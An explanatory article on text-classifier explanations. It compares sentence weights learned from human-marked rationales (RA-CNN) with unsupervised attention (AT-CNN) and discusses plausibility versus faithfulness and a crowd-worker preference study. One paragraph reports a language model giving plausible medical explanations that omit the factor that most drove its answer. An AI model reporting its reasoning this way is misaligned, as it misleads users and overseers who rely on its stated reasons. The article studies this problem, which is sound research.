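# Do people prefer explanations from models trained on human rationales to explanations from learned sentence weights?

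## What is a rationale, and what makes an explanation plausible or faithful?

A text classifier assigns a document one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute a label from a very large set of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from those numbers. One of the simplest ways to explain a label is to point to a few passages of the document as support for it, and each of these passages is called a *rationale*. A model can learn which passages to point to from examples that people marked by hand, or from the document labels alone. Researchers can ask human judges whether they prefer the explanations learned from hand-marked examples, but it is harder to determine whether the preferred explanation also describes what the model did.

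*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) includes an example based on a review, labeled positive, of a film about a man named Archer and the New York society that hems him in. One explanation of the label consists of three sentences from the review. The first calls the performances "absolutely breathtaking", the second praises some touches of the filmmaking and Joanne Woodward's narration, and the third calls the supporting cast wonderful. A reader who saw only these sentences would guess the label at once. The review also contains sentences that describe the plot, such as one about the limits that society places on Archer. An explanation made of those would tell the reader what the film is about, but very little about why the review counts as positive.

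Most people would presumably call the sentences of praise the better explanation, but they can judge this from the review and the label, without knowing anything about the classifier.

### Vectors, weights and attention

The classifiers discussed here first turn each sentence into a *vector*, a list of numbers computed from the sentence's words. They then add the sentence vectors to get one vector for the whole document, which they convert into a probability for each label. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, over many labelled examples, until it predicts the right labels more often.

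Plain addition counts every sentence equally, which is a problem when a review mixes praise, complaint and plot summary. If vectors had only two numbers, the first high for praise and the second high for complaint, a sentence of praise might have the vector (4, 0), a sentence of plot (1, 1) and a minor complaint (0, 3). (Real vectors are much longer, and their numbers rarely have such clear meanings.) The sum is (5, 4), which is close to a tie. A *sentence weight* is a number by which the model multiplies a sentence's vector before adding it to the others. With weights of 0.9 for the praise, 0.1 for the plot and 0.2 for the complaint, the sum becomes (3.7, 0.7), which is clearly positive.

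These weights also provide an explanation with almost no extra work. A system can rank the sentences by weight and show the reader the highest-ranked ones. Strout and colleagues showed the top three.

The part of the network that computes the weights from the sentence vectors is usually called *attention*. In *unsupervised attention*, people label the documents but don't mark which sentences matter, so the network learns the weights, along with everything else, only from its errors in predicting the document labels. In *supervised attention*, people also mark the sentences that support the label, and the network learns to give such sentences high weights. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, built a network of each type, RA-CNN with human marks and AT-CNN without them.

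### Where human rationales come from

Collecting rationales to train a learning program goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They wanted to train more accurate classifiers with less data, not to explain decisions to users. A label marks a review as positive but doesn't show which of its several hundred words made it so. A program can learn this from enough labelled reviews, but labelling that many takes effort. Zaidan and colleagues reasoned that a person who labels a review has already found the evidence while reading and could mark it with little extra effort.

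The researchers used an existing collection of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews from the Internet Movie Database, written before 2002 by 312 authors. The compilers of the collection had kept only reviews with a rather high or rather low numerical rating, so the labels are clearer than those of reviews in general. Most of the texts still mix praise, criticism and factual description, and a mostly critical review can end in a recommendation.

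Annotators were asked to highlight the words and phrases in a positive review that would tell someone to see the film, and those in a negative review that would tell someone to stay away. They had to mark enough to give "convincing support" for the label, but not everything, and they could skim parts where they expected few rationales, such as plot summaries. The sample rationales included "the romance was enchanting" and "don't go see this movie".

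One of the three authors then marked passages in 1,800 of the 2,000 reviews, averaging 8.55 per review, and left the other 200 unmarked for testing. The marked passages were often shorter than a sentence. Zhang and colleagues' network works on sentences, so they counted any sentence that contained a marked passage as a rationale. The average review has about 32 sentences, of which 8 are rationales by this count.

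Zaidan and colleagues put the marks to use in a support vector machine, a classifier that, in this application, gives each word a score and adds up the scores of the words in a document. For every marked passage they made a copy of the review with that passage deleted. Write *w* for the list of word scores, *x* for a positive review and *v* for the copy. Besides the usual demand that the label come out right, training then aims at

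*w · x − w · v ≥ μ*

so that the original scores higher than the copy by at least a margin *μ*. (For negative reviews the sign flips, and the method tolerates some misses at a penalty.) The thought behind the formula is that a good classifier should become less sure of its label once the evidence for it is gone. Researchers who test explanations took up the same device of deleting the evidence more than a decade later.

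Two of the authors and two paid students marked rationales in a further sample of 100 reviews. The least thorough annotator marked about 5 passages per review and the most thorough about 11. Of the least thorough annotator's passages, 91 percent overlapped with a mark by at least one other annotator, compared with 76 percent of the most thorough annotator's. So people largely agree on the most conspicuous evidence but differ over how much more to mark. In a few odd cases, two annotators marked the same words in support of opposite labels. One of these passages contains both criticism and praise, beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

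These marks are incomplete by design. In *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for testing models that give rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) describe human rationales in general as sufficient to support a label but not always comprehensive, and they had annotators mark some of the film reviews again to capture all the evidence. The marks were also chosen to persuade, since the annotator of the 1,800 reviews knew the labels and picked out passages that would convince another reader of them. A model that learns to reproduce such marks learns to find persuasive passages, and probably to pass over plot summary as well. This is useful, but it does not guarantee that the passages account for the model's own decision.

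### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, still uses the terms in much the same sense and keeps their evaluation separate.

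Suppose a hospital group trains a classifier to detect pneumonia from patient records. One of its hospitals specialises in severe lung disease, so the hospital's name, which appears at the top of every record, predicts the diagnosis well, and the classifier learns to rely on it. However, the classifier's explanations come from a component trained on doctors' highlights, and they display the sentences about fever, cough and rapid breathing. Such an explanation is plausible because a doctor would find it convincing, but it is unfaithful because it omits the name the classifier relied on. An explanation that displayed the hospital's name would be faithful, even though it would seem absurd to the doctor. It would also be much more useful, because it would reveal that the classifier may fail at other hospitals.

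The hospital is invented, but researchers have measured similar cases. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), researchers gave a medical exam question to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that explains its answers in prose. They estimated how strongly each piece of information in the question affected the answer by changing or removing it. The patient's living conditions had the largest effect, at 1.32 on their scale, and the next largest effect was 0.38. The model's explanations left out the living conditions 84 percent of the time, yet always mentioned the physical examination findings, whose effect was 0.05. This is a single question, selected to illustrate unfaithfulness, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that an explanation can give plausible medical reasons and still omit the information that most affected the answer.

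Faithfulness also comes in degrees. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of models that support clinical decisions, gives an example in which a model cited a patient's unusual physical features and the mother's substance use, but heart anomalies and two other conditions drove its answer instead. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation method will be strictly faithful on every input, because an explanation is an approximation that leaves something out. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

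How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on how people use it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, have the same worry about doctors who accept a model's stated reasons without checking them. Faithfulness matters less to someone who only wants to find the telling sentences in a long review, because sentences that support the label are useful whether or not the model relied on them.

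Researchers measure plausibility either by checking how closely the model's highlights match those of human annotators or by asking people directly, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes. They usually measure faithfulness by removing either the rationale or everything except the rationale, and observing how the model's confidence changes. DeYoung and colleagues call these measures *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*, respectively.

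### Three contrasts in one question

The question of whether people prefer explanations from models trained on human rationales to those from learned sentence weights combines three contrasts that are better considered separately.

One distinction concerns supervision, meaning whether people marked the supporting passages or the model had only document labels to learn from. The phrase "learned sentence weights" can mislead because RA-CNN and AT-CNN both learn sentence weights. RA-CNN learns them using passages that people marked, while AT-CNN uses only document labels.

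Faithfulness also depends on how much of the text reaches the classifier. Under *soft weighting*, every sentence enters the document vector in proportion to its weight. An explanation that shows the top three sentences of a 32-sentence review therefore leaves out 29 others that also contributed. If the weights sum to one and the top three sentences have weights of 0.1 each, the omitted sentences hold 0.7 of the total weight. Under *hard selection*, one part of the model selects some of the text and a second part classifies from that text alone. The second part of such a *select-then-predict* model cannot have used words it never received, and DeYoung and colleagues regard these explanations as faithful by construction. However, the explanations don't show why the first part selected those words.

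Supervision and selection vary independently, which gives four possible designs:

| | Soft weighting | Hard selection |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from marked passages | RA-CNN | A selector that learns from human rationales, followed by a separate classifier |
| Learns from document labels only | AT-CNN | A selector and a classifier that learn together from the labels |

The remaining contrast is between two measures of an explanation, plausibility (whether people like it) and faithfulness (whether it reflects what the model used). Any of the four designs could in principle do well on one and badly on the other, although hard selection leaves less room for explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

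Different evidence bears on each contrast. RA-CNN and AT-CNN both use soft weighting and differ mainly in supervision, so when judges compare their top sentences side by side, the judges' choices show how supervision affects plausibility only. Ratings of select-then-predict models bear on hard selection. Neither the comparisons nor the ratings can settle whether an explanation is faithful, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. To assess faithfulness, researchers need to test the model itself by removing the rationale, or everything except the rationale, and measuring how far the model's confidence falls.

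## How do the two kinds of sentence-weighting model work?

RA-CNN and AT-CNN extend a simpler network, which Zhang and colleagues call Doc-CNN. Doc-CNN adds the sentence vectors without weighting them. RA-CNN weights each sentence by the estimated probability that it is a rationale, and AT-CNN takes its weights from unsupervised attention.

### From words to a document vector

A CNN, or *convolutional neural network*, compares short runs of words with patterns it has learned. The network first turns each word into a *word embedding*, a vector computed from a large body of text so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. For the film reviews, Zhang and colleagues started with embeddings of 300 numbers derived from Google News, so a ten-word sentence becomes a table with ten rows and 300 columns.

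A *filter* is a smaller table of learned numbers, with three, four or five rows. The network lays a three-row filter over words one to three, multiplies each number in the filter by the number beneath it, and adds up the products. It repeats this for words two to four, and so on, which gives eight results for a ten-word sentence. It sets negative results to zero and keeps only the largest result. Each filter contributes one number, which shows how strongly its pattern occurs anywhere in the sentence. One filter might give a high number for "are absolutely breathtaking" and similar phrases. Doc-CNN, RA-CNN and AT-CNN have 20 filters of each height, so their sentence vectors have 60 numbers.

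Write *x_j* for the vector of sentence *j* and *n* for the number of sentences. Doc-CNN computes the document vector *d* as

*d = x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n*

For each label *k*, the network also learns a list of 60 numbers, *w_k*. It multiplies these by the numbers in *d*, pair by pair, and adds the products to get a score for the label, written *w_k · d*. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

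*p(k) = exp(w_k · d) / [exp(w_pos · d) + exp(w_neg · d)]*

Here *exp(z)* means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *z*. Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing makes the probabilities add up to one. With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. If the score for "positive" exceeds the score for "negative" by *s*, the probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)), which is 0.5 when *s* is zero. Training adjusts the embeddings, the filters and the lists *w_k* to raise the probability of the correct label.

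### How RA-CNN learns its weights

RA-CNN trains in two stages, and the first uses only single sentences. Each sentence in the training documents belongs to one of three classes. A sentence that an annotator marked in a positive review is a positive rationale, one that an annotator marked in a negative review is a negative rationale, and all others are neutral. The network computes the sentence vector *x_j* and then a probability for each class *c*:

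*p_c,j = exp(v_c · x_j) / [exp(v_pos · x_j) + exp(v_neg · x_j) + exp(v_neu · x_j)]*

The model uses the lists *v_pos*, *v_neg* and *v_neu* to classify sentences, just as it uses the lists *w_k* to classify documents. Training adjusts them, together with the embeddings and filters, until the probabilities fit the annotators' marks. Zhang and colleagues tried a version with only two classes, rationale and non-rationale, which performed worse.

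Most sentences are neutral, so a network could do well at this stage by labeling every sentence neutral. To prevent this, the researchers drew a new sample with equal numbers of sentences from each class before each pass through the data.

The second stage trains the document classifier. The weight *a_j* of a sentence is the larger of its two rationale probabilities, and the document vector is the weighted sum:

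*a_j = max(p_pos,j , p_neg,j)*

*d = a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2 + … + a_n x_n*

The rest works as in Doc-CNN. Because the formula takes the larger probability, a complaint in a mostly positive review can still get a high weight. The weight reflects how much the sentence resembles evidence for either label, and the sentence's vector encodes which label it supports.

The second stage starts with the embeddings and filters from the first and keeps adjusting them, but it holds the lists *v_c* fixed. The sentence weights can still change because they also depend on the sentence vectors, which change with the embeddings and filters. A weight that starts as an estimate of whether a person would mark the sentence can therefore drift towards whatever helps predict the document label. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this drift. They tried alternating between the sentence task and the document task, a common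 way to train one network on two tasks, but it did not work well here.

To explain a label, RA-CNN can display the sentences with the highest probability of being rationales. When Zhang and colleagues introduce the model, they rank the sentences of a positive document by *p_pos* alone, but for their printed examples they use the larger of *p_pos* and *p_neg*. In a mixed review, the second ranking can list a strong complaint among the reasons for a positive label. In one of their examples, from an unfavourable review of *The English Patient*, the reviewer calls the acting and the desert cinematography the film's "only redeeming qualities". A reader recognises this as criticism, though most of its words are praise. Zhang and colleagues also state that the top-ranked sentences influenced the classification most, which is true only if a large weight means a large influence.

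### How AT-CNN learns its weights

AT-CNN skips the sentence stage and learns its weights while it learns to classify documents. Zhang and colleagues took the method from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*. It has two steps:

*h_j = tanh(W x_j + b)*

*a_j = exp(u · h_j) / [exp(u · h_1) + exp(u · h_2) + … + exp(u · h_n)]*

In the first step, the learned table *W* and the learned list *b* turn the sentence vector into a new list of numbers, and the function *tanh* squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. AT-CNN then compares the result, *h_j*, with the *context vector* *u*, a learned list that is the same for every sentence in every document. The product *u · h_j* is high when the two lists are similar in direction. The softmax in the second step runs over the sentences of a document rather than over labels, so the sentence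 weights in each document add up to one. AT-CNN then forms the weighted sum *d* as RA-CNN does.

Yang and colleagues compare a context vector to a fixed question about which parts of the text are informative. The vector starts out random, and training adjusts it using only errors on document labels. Suppose the network gives a positive review too low a probability of being positive. A higher weight for a sentence of praise would reduce the error, so training changes *u*, *W* and *b* to raise that weight. Over many reviews, the kinds of sentence that help most tend to gain weight. However, training does not directly penalize a high weight on a plot summary if the labels are correct.

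AT-CNN also simplifies the original design. Yang and colleagues' network has attention over words as well as sentences, and it processes the sentences in both directions, so each sentence's representation includes information from its neighbours. Their example of the benefit is a restaurant review that says "I don't even like scallops" and then praises the scallops. The first remark could be read as a complaint on its own, but their network gives it little weight. In AT-CNN, each sentence vector comes from that sentence alone, so *u · h_j* cannot reflect such context.

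Zhang and colleagues also had far less training data, with 1,800 film reviews with rationales compared to 335,018 reviews in the smallest of Yang and colleagues' six datasets. Learning which sentences matter from document labels alone is presumably much harder with so few documents, so AT-CNN's performance may understate what unsupervised attention can do.

### A worked example

The following review and all its numbers are invented. The review has three sentences, one of plot, one of praise and one of complaint. Each sentence vector has two numbers instead of 60. The score is the first number of the document vector minus the second, and a higher score means "positive". Both networks get the same sentence vectors, to isolate the effect of the weights.

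| Sentence | Vector | RA-CNN weight | AT-CNN weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Praise | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Complaint | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The RA-CNN weights come from the sentence classifier. It might give the complaint probabilities of 0.1 for positive rationale, 0.6 for negative rationale and 0.3 for neutral. The weight is the larger of the first two, 0.6. The AT-CNN weights come from comparing the sentences with the context vector. If *u · h_j* is 1.79 for the plot, 1.10 for the praise and 0 for the complaint, the exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their total of 10 gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

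RA-CNN then computes

*d = 0.1 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.9 × (1.0, 0.2) + 0.6 × (0.1, 0.9) = (1.01, 0.77)*

The score is 1.01 − 0.77 = 0.24, and the probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.24)) = 0.560. For AT-CNN,

*d = 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.3 × (1.0, 0.2) + 0.1 × (0.1, 0.9) = (0.61, 0.45)*

which gives a score of 0.16 and a probability of 0.540. Doc-CNN, without weights, would get (1.6, 1.6), a score of zero and a probability of exactly 0.5.

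Both weighted networks classify the review as positive, but RA-CNN's explanation would show the praise first, while AT-CNN's would show the plot sentence first. The plot sentence has the largest weight in AT-CNN, but it adds equal amounts to both numbers, so it doesn't change the score.

RA-CNN also gives a slightly higher probability, because its weights add up to 1.6 rather than one, which raises its score. Dividing them by 1.6 would reduce the score to 0.15 and the probability to 0.537, just below that of AT-CNN. RA-CNN separates praise from complaint less sharply than AT-CNN does, giving the praise 1.5 times the weight of the complaint, compared with three times in AT-CNN.

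### Do the models differ only in their use of rationales?

RA-CNN uses human rationales to learn sentence weights and AT-CNN doesn't, but their equations show other differences too. Strout and colleagues, who later showed both networks' explanations to human judges, write that the use of rationales is the only difference. If it were, any preference among the judges would be due to the rationales.

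One difference is the total weight. In AT-CNN the weights of a document always add up to one, so the document vector is a weighted average. In RA-CNN each weight depends only on its own sentence, and the total can be anything between zero and the number of sentences. If the invented review contained every sentence twice, AT-CNN would halve each weight and get the same score, 0.16. RA-CNN would keep its weights and double its score to 0.48, which raises the probability to 0.618. RA-CNN can therefore add up evidence over a long review, while AT-CNN can only divide a fixed amount of weight. In a review without any opinions, all of RA-CNN's weights could be close to zero, but AT-CNN's would still add up to one.

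This difference could well affect accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues built Doc-CNN, they tried averaging the sentence vectors instead of adding them, and adding worked better in informal tests. Yang and colleagues point out that a context vector of zeros gives every sentence the same weight, in which case AT-CNN would compute that average. Part of RA-CNN's advantage over AT-CNN might therefore come from adding the vectors rather than from the human marks. The effect on explanations is less direct, because dividing all the weights in a document by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so a trained network would display the same three sentences either way. But training with a different formula might have produced a different order.

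In RA-CNN, the rationales also shape the sentence vectors. Its embeddings and filters learn from the marked sentences before the network is trained on document labels, so its sentence vectors already tend to separate praise, complaint and neutral text when the second stage begins. AT-CNN learns its filters from document labels alone. In practice, the two networks would therefore have different vectors for the same sentence, unlike in the worked example. Any benefit from better sentence vectors would still come from the rationales, but comparing the two networks cannot show how much of the benefit comes from those vectors and how much from better weights.

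The two models may also have been tuned differently. The *dropout* rate is the share of numbers in a sentence vector that the network randomly sets to zero during training so that it doesn't depend on a few of them. Zhang and colleagues tried rates from 0 to 0.9 for RA-CNN and remark that this setting mattered more than the others. They describe no such search for AT-CNN.

Strout and colleagues' statement is right about which model received the human marks, but too strong as a description of the two networks. The comparison tests one complete way of using rationales against one form of unsupervised attention.

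A stricter test would keep AT-CNN as it is and change only what it learns from. Zhang and colleagues suggest a suitable network in their conclusion, a hybrid that incurs an extra penalty whenever its attention disagrees with the human marks. Training would then minimise

*L = L_label + λ L_rationale*

where *L_label* measures the error on document labels, *L_rationale* measures the mismatch between the attention weights and the marks, and *λ* sets how much the mismatch counts. With *λ* at zero the network is simply AT-CNN, and with a higher *λ* it has the same equations and the same parts but also learns from people.

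*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes recent work that adds a similar penalty to BERT-like language models adapted for classification. The marks in that work apply to words or parts of words rather than whole sentences. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) rebuilds two such methods for detecting hate speech and compares several formulas for the mismatch between attention and marks, including the squared difference.

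### How accurate were they?

Zhang and colleagues tested the networks on the film reviews and on four medical datasets. For the reviews, they divided the 1,800 annotated texts into nine groups of 200, trained on eight groups and tested on the ninth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. Because random elements in training change the result, they ran the procedure five times and reported the average.

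The medical datasets concern the *risk of bias* in clinical trials, that is, the risk that flaws in how researchers ran a trial distort its result. A classifier receives the full text of a journal article and judges one aspect of the trial:

- *Random sequence generation*: did chance alone determine which treatment each patient got?
- *Allocation concealment*: could the person who assigned patients to groups find out the assignments?
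- *Blinding of participants and personnel*: did patients or staff know who was getting which treatment?
- *Blinding of outcome assessment*: did the people who measured the results know?

Experts who judge risk of bias record supporting sentences, which served as the rationales. These are rare. The articles have about 300 sentences each, but the dataset on random sequence generation has on average only 0.31 rationales per article, so at least 69 percent of its articles have none. RA-CNN correctly judged one trial to be at low risk of bias in the blinding of outcome assessment, and extracted the sentence "The study was performed double blind".

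| Accuracy in percent (2016) | Doc-CNN | AT-CNN | RA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87.14 | 86.69 | 90.43 |
| Random sequence generation | 72.60 | 74.14 | 77.42 |
| Allocation concealment | 72.92 | 73.66 | 76.14 |
| Blinding of participants and personnel | 74.24 | 74.29 | 76.47 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 63.64 | 63.34 | 69.67 |

RA-CNN was the most accurate of the three models on every dataset, and its worst repetition beat AT-CNN's best. Its lead over AT-CNN ranged from 2.18 points on the blinding of participants and personnel to 6.33 points on the blinding of outcome assessment. The outcome assessment dataset was also the smallest medical one, with 2,706 articles. Unsupervised attention helped much less. AT-CNN clearly beat Doc-CNN only on random sequence generation and allocation concealment, and it was slightly less accurate than Doc-CNN on the film reviews.

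Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the support vector machine that Zaidan and colleagues trained with rationales in 2007. It reached 88.89 percent on the film reviews, more than AT-CNN, a far more complex classifier. On random sequence generation it reached only 72.54 percent, less than the 74.82 percent reached by a support vector machine that used single words and word pairs but no rationales. Rationales can evidently improve a classifier, but how much they help depends on the method and the task.

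These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, use the same film reviews to test how well a newer classifier's rationales match human ones. They consider the classification task so simple that any mismatch is unlikely to come from a failure to understand the review.

Risk of bias has remained difficult to assess, partly because experts disagree about it. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of four language models from spring 2025 with published expert judgements. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.27 and 0.39 with an older assessment tool and between 0.06 and 0.13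 with its successor. Trained human reviewers typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20 with the newer tool. These values cannot be compared with the 2016 accuracies, which measure something else on different articles.

Strout and colleagues rebuilt all three networks for their own comparison and trained them on the 1,800 annotated film reviews. They ran several trials of each network and kept the best. On the 200 remaining reviews, Doc-CNN reached 86.00 percent accuracy, AT-CNN 88.50 and RA-CNN 90.00. This time AT-CNN did better than Doc-CNN, which Strout and colleagues said might be due to small differences in how they built it. AT-CNN also came much closer to RA-CNN than in 2016, trailing it by 1.5 points, or three reviews.

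## Which sentences did human judges prefer?

Zhang and colleagues hinted that RA-CNN's weights would make good explanations, but they measured only the model's accuracy. Strout and colleagues tested this by showing people the top three sentences from RA-CNN and the top three from AT-CNN and asking which set better supported the label. The judges had no preference in more than a third of the reviews. In the rest, they chose RA-CNN's sentences about twice as often as AT-CNN's.

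### What the judges saw

The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each task showed a film review's label and two copies of the review, in random order. One copy had RA-CNN's three highest-weighted sentences highlighted, and the other had AT-CNN's. The worker picked the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or chose "equal", and wrote a brief reason. The paper does not report these reasons, so readers can't tell whether "equal" meant that both sets were good or that both were poor.

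The sample task shows two copies of a positive review of *A River Runs Through It*, with the words "It is a masterpiece" highlighted in both. The instructions explain that the author of a positive review considered the film to be of high quality, but they don't mention a classifier.

Strout and colleagues took several precautions against careless work. They admitted only workers with the "Master" qualification, which Mechanical Turk gives to those it considers its best. They also included a question with a known answer and discarded all responses from anyone who got it wrong. An answer counted only if at least two of the remaining workers agreed on it. Three workers were enough for more than 90 percent of the reviews, and the rest needed a fourth to break the tie.

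Three people who each picked one of three answers at random would produce a majority 78 percent of the time, so that figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. The paper gives no measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and it counts a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one. Some of the votes were probably close to guesses. Guessing tends to even out the results, though, so it more likely hid part of a preference than created one.

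The workers saw only the 166 of 200 test reviews that both networks had classified correctly. This kept the comparison clean, since both copies of a review carried the same correct label. It also excluded every review in which an explanation might have helped someone notice a mistake.

### What they chose

After the main comparison, Strout and colleagues ran a second to check that AT-CNN's sentences were at least better than three sentences picked at random. The paper gives the results as percentages. The review counts in brackets are calculated from these percentages, assuming 166 reviews in each comparison.

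| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-CNN against AT-CNN | 43.47% (72) | 20.48% (34) | 36.14% (60) |
| AT-CNN against random sentences | 57.23% (95) | 15.66% (26) | 27.12% (45) |

The 43.47 percent is probably a misprint for 43.37 percent, which is 72 of the 166 reviews. No whole number of reviews gives 43.47 percent, and the three printed shares in that row add up to 100.09 percent.

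Leaving out the ties, RA-CNN won 72 of 106 reviews, or about 68 percent. Strout and colleagues report no statistical test, but a two-sided sign test can be applied to these counts. If the workers had no real preference, each model would be equally likely to win each decided review, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 72 to 34, in either direction, would be roughly 0.0003. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for RA-CNN's lead. The size of the lead is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 59 to 76 percent for RA-CNN's share of the decided reviews.

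Both calculations treat the reviews as independent, so they may overstate how certain the result is. One worker could have judged many reviews, so a few people with unusual tastes could have affected much of the result. The paper doesn't say how many workers took part.

DeYoung and colleagues say that people preferred the rationales from the model trained with human rationales. The direction is right, but the workers preferred RA-CNN's sentences in fewer than half of the reviews. In the other 94, they either saw no difference (about a third of all reviews) or preferred AT-CNN's sentences (about one in five).

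AT-CNN's sentences beat random ones in 95 of the 121 decided reviews, or 79 percent, a wider margin than RA-CNN's over AT-CNN. AT-CNN, which learned only from document labels, had therefore already found much of what the workers were looking for. Strout and colleagues likewise conclude that unsupervised attention can provide helpful explanations.

Random sentences still won or tied in 71 reviews. Film reviews are full of opinion. In the annotated reviews, about 8 of 32 sentences are rationales, so three sentences drawn at random will include at least one 59 percent of the time. Random highlighting is harder to beat here than it would be in the medical articles, where most of the 300 or so sentences are unrelated to the risk of bias.

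### How the two sets of sentences differed

The two networks often highlighted some of the same sentences. They had no sentence in common in 33.5 percent of the test reviews, one in 43.1 percent, two in 22.2 percent and all three in 1.2 percent. On average, they shared about 0.9 sentences out of three, compared with about 0.3 for two random sets of three from a 32-sentence review.

The two networks' selections overlapped far more than they would by chance, even though one network was trained without human rationales. The overlap must also account for some of the ties, because when two sets share two sentences, the worker is comparing only one sentence with another. The networks gave their highest weight to the same sentence in only 18.6 percent of the reviews. Strout and colleagues showed three sentences from each network so that workers would have something to compare even when the top sentences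 matched, although showing one would have made the contrast sharper.

The paper prints two examples of what the networks highlighted. In the review of the film about Archer and New York society, RA-CNN highlighted the three sentences of praise. Of AT-CNN's top two sentences, one covered the limits society places on Archer and the other a marriage between two prestigious families. Its third, on the wonderful supporting cast, was also RA-CNN's third.

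The other example is a negative review of a comedy about three men who sell drugs to raise money. In RA-CNN's top-ranked sentence, the reviewer complains that the jokes are obvious and mostly "fall flat". In the second, the reviewer says anyone who watches the film sober will see "how truly awful it is", and in the third, they wish the film had kept to its rebellious tone. AT-CNN also selected the "truly awful" sentence but ranked it third, below a sentence that only describes the plot and one about an actor who stands out only because his character spends most of the film in prison.

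Strout and colleagues describe both of these higher-ranked sentences as mainly plot, though the second also includes a complaint about "obvious gags". Still, a reader who wants to know why the review is negative would learn more from RA-CNN's set. The examples suggest that the workers preferred RA-CNN because it selected less plot summary. That would make sense, since its training marks came from an annotator who was looking for reasons to see or avoid a film. But Strout and colleagues didn't count how many of each network's sentences were plot, so this explanation is likely but based on only two reviews.

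### How far the result reaches

The workers chose the sentences that best supported a label. Zaidan and colleagues' annotator had done a very similar task to produce RA-CNN's training data, marking passages that gave convincing support for a label. RA-CNN's win is unsurprising because it had in effect been trained for the workers' task, while AT-CNN had been trained for something else.

The result is still informative. One person marked the passages, in reviews that the workers never saw, and what RA-CNN learned from them carried over to new reviews and to the judgement of strangers. What the workers could not assess is whether the highlighted sentences had led the network to its label. (Preference questions have other weaknesses too, which are not specific to this experiment.)

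The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the human marks, because the two networks also differ in other ways. It also covers only the most accurate trained copy of each network. Because training involves chance, two copies of AT-CNN with similar accuracy might rank the sentences of a review quite differently. The sign test indicates that RA-CNN's lead would probably hold up on more reviews of the same kind with these two copies, but it doesn't show what would happen with newly trained ones. Judging three or four copies of each network would have answered this, but would have taken three or four times as much work.

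Fixing the number of highlighted sentences at three prevented either network from winning simply by highlighting more. But three is an arbitrary number for reviews with about eight rationales each, and some reviews may have one decisive sentence and little else worth showing. RA-CNN's weights are probabilities, so it could in principle highlight every sentence above some threshold instead. The experiment didn't test whether people would find that more useful.

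The study also didn't compare RA-CNN's sentences with sentences chosen by a person. RA-CNN would almost certainly have beaten random sentences, since AT-CNN did, but nobody knows how close its choices came to a careful human reader's. The 72 wins would look modest if the workers had much preferred the human choices, while RA-CNN would have had little room left to improve if they had found the two equally good. The 200 test reviews had no human marks, so this comparison would have required new annotation.

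Finally, the results all come from one collection of film reviews, in which opinion and plot are easy to tell apart. In the clinical trial articles, rationales are rare and recognising them takes training, so crowd workers would be poor judges of the explanations. Human marks might help more there, because unsupervised attention has so little evidence to use, or they might help less, because there are fewer marks to learn from.

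### Reviews that both networks got wrong

Strout and colleagues also looked at the reviews that both networks misclassified. RA-CNN's sentences tended to support the wrong label, while AT-CNN's more often supported the correct one.

The accuracy figures imply that RA-CNN got 180 reviews right and AT-CNN 177, with 166 in common, which leaves only about nine that both got wrong. No workers judged them, and Strout and colleagues call the analysis too small to be conclusive. But it leads them to ask whether an explanation should offer the best support for a decision or is more useful if it brings the decision into question.

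Which explanation is more helpful depends on what the reader wants to do. Suppose a classifier labels a positive review as negative. An explanation with three harsh sentences makes the label look justified, and a hurried reader will accept it. If the explanation has three sentences of praise instead, the mismatch is obvious and the reader may check the review. AT-CNN's sentences would be more helpful here, although they look worse by the main experiment's standard.

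On the other hand, the harsh sentences may be what misled the classifier. If so, the explanation that shows them is more informative for someone trying to fix the classifier. A reader who sees the sentences of praise can tell that the classifier made an error, but not why. AT-CNN may have helped by accident, by giving its highest weights to sentences that didn't determine its answer.

### Has anyone repeated the comparison with newer models?

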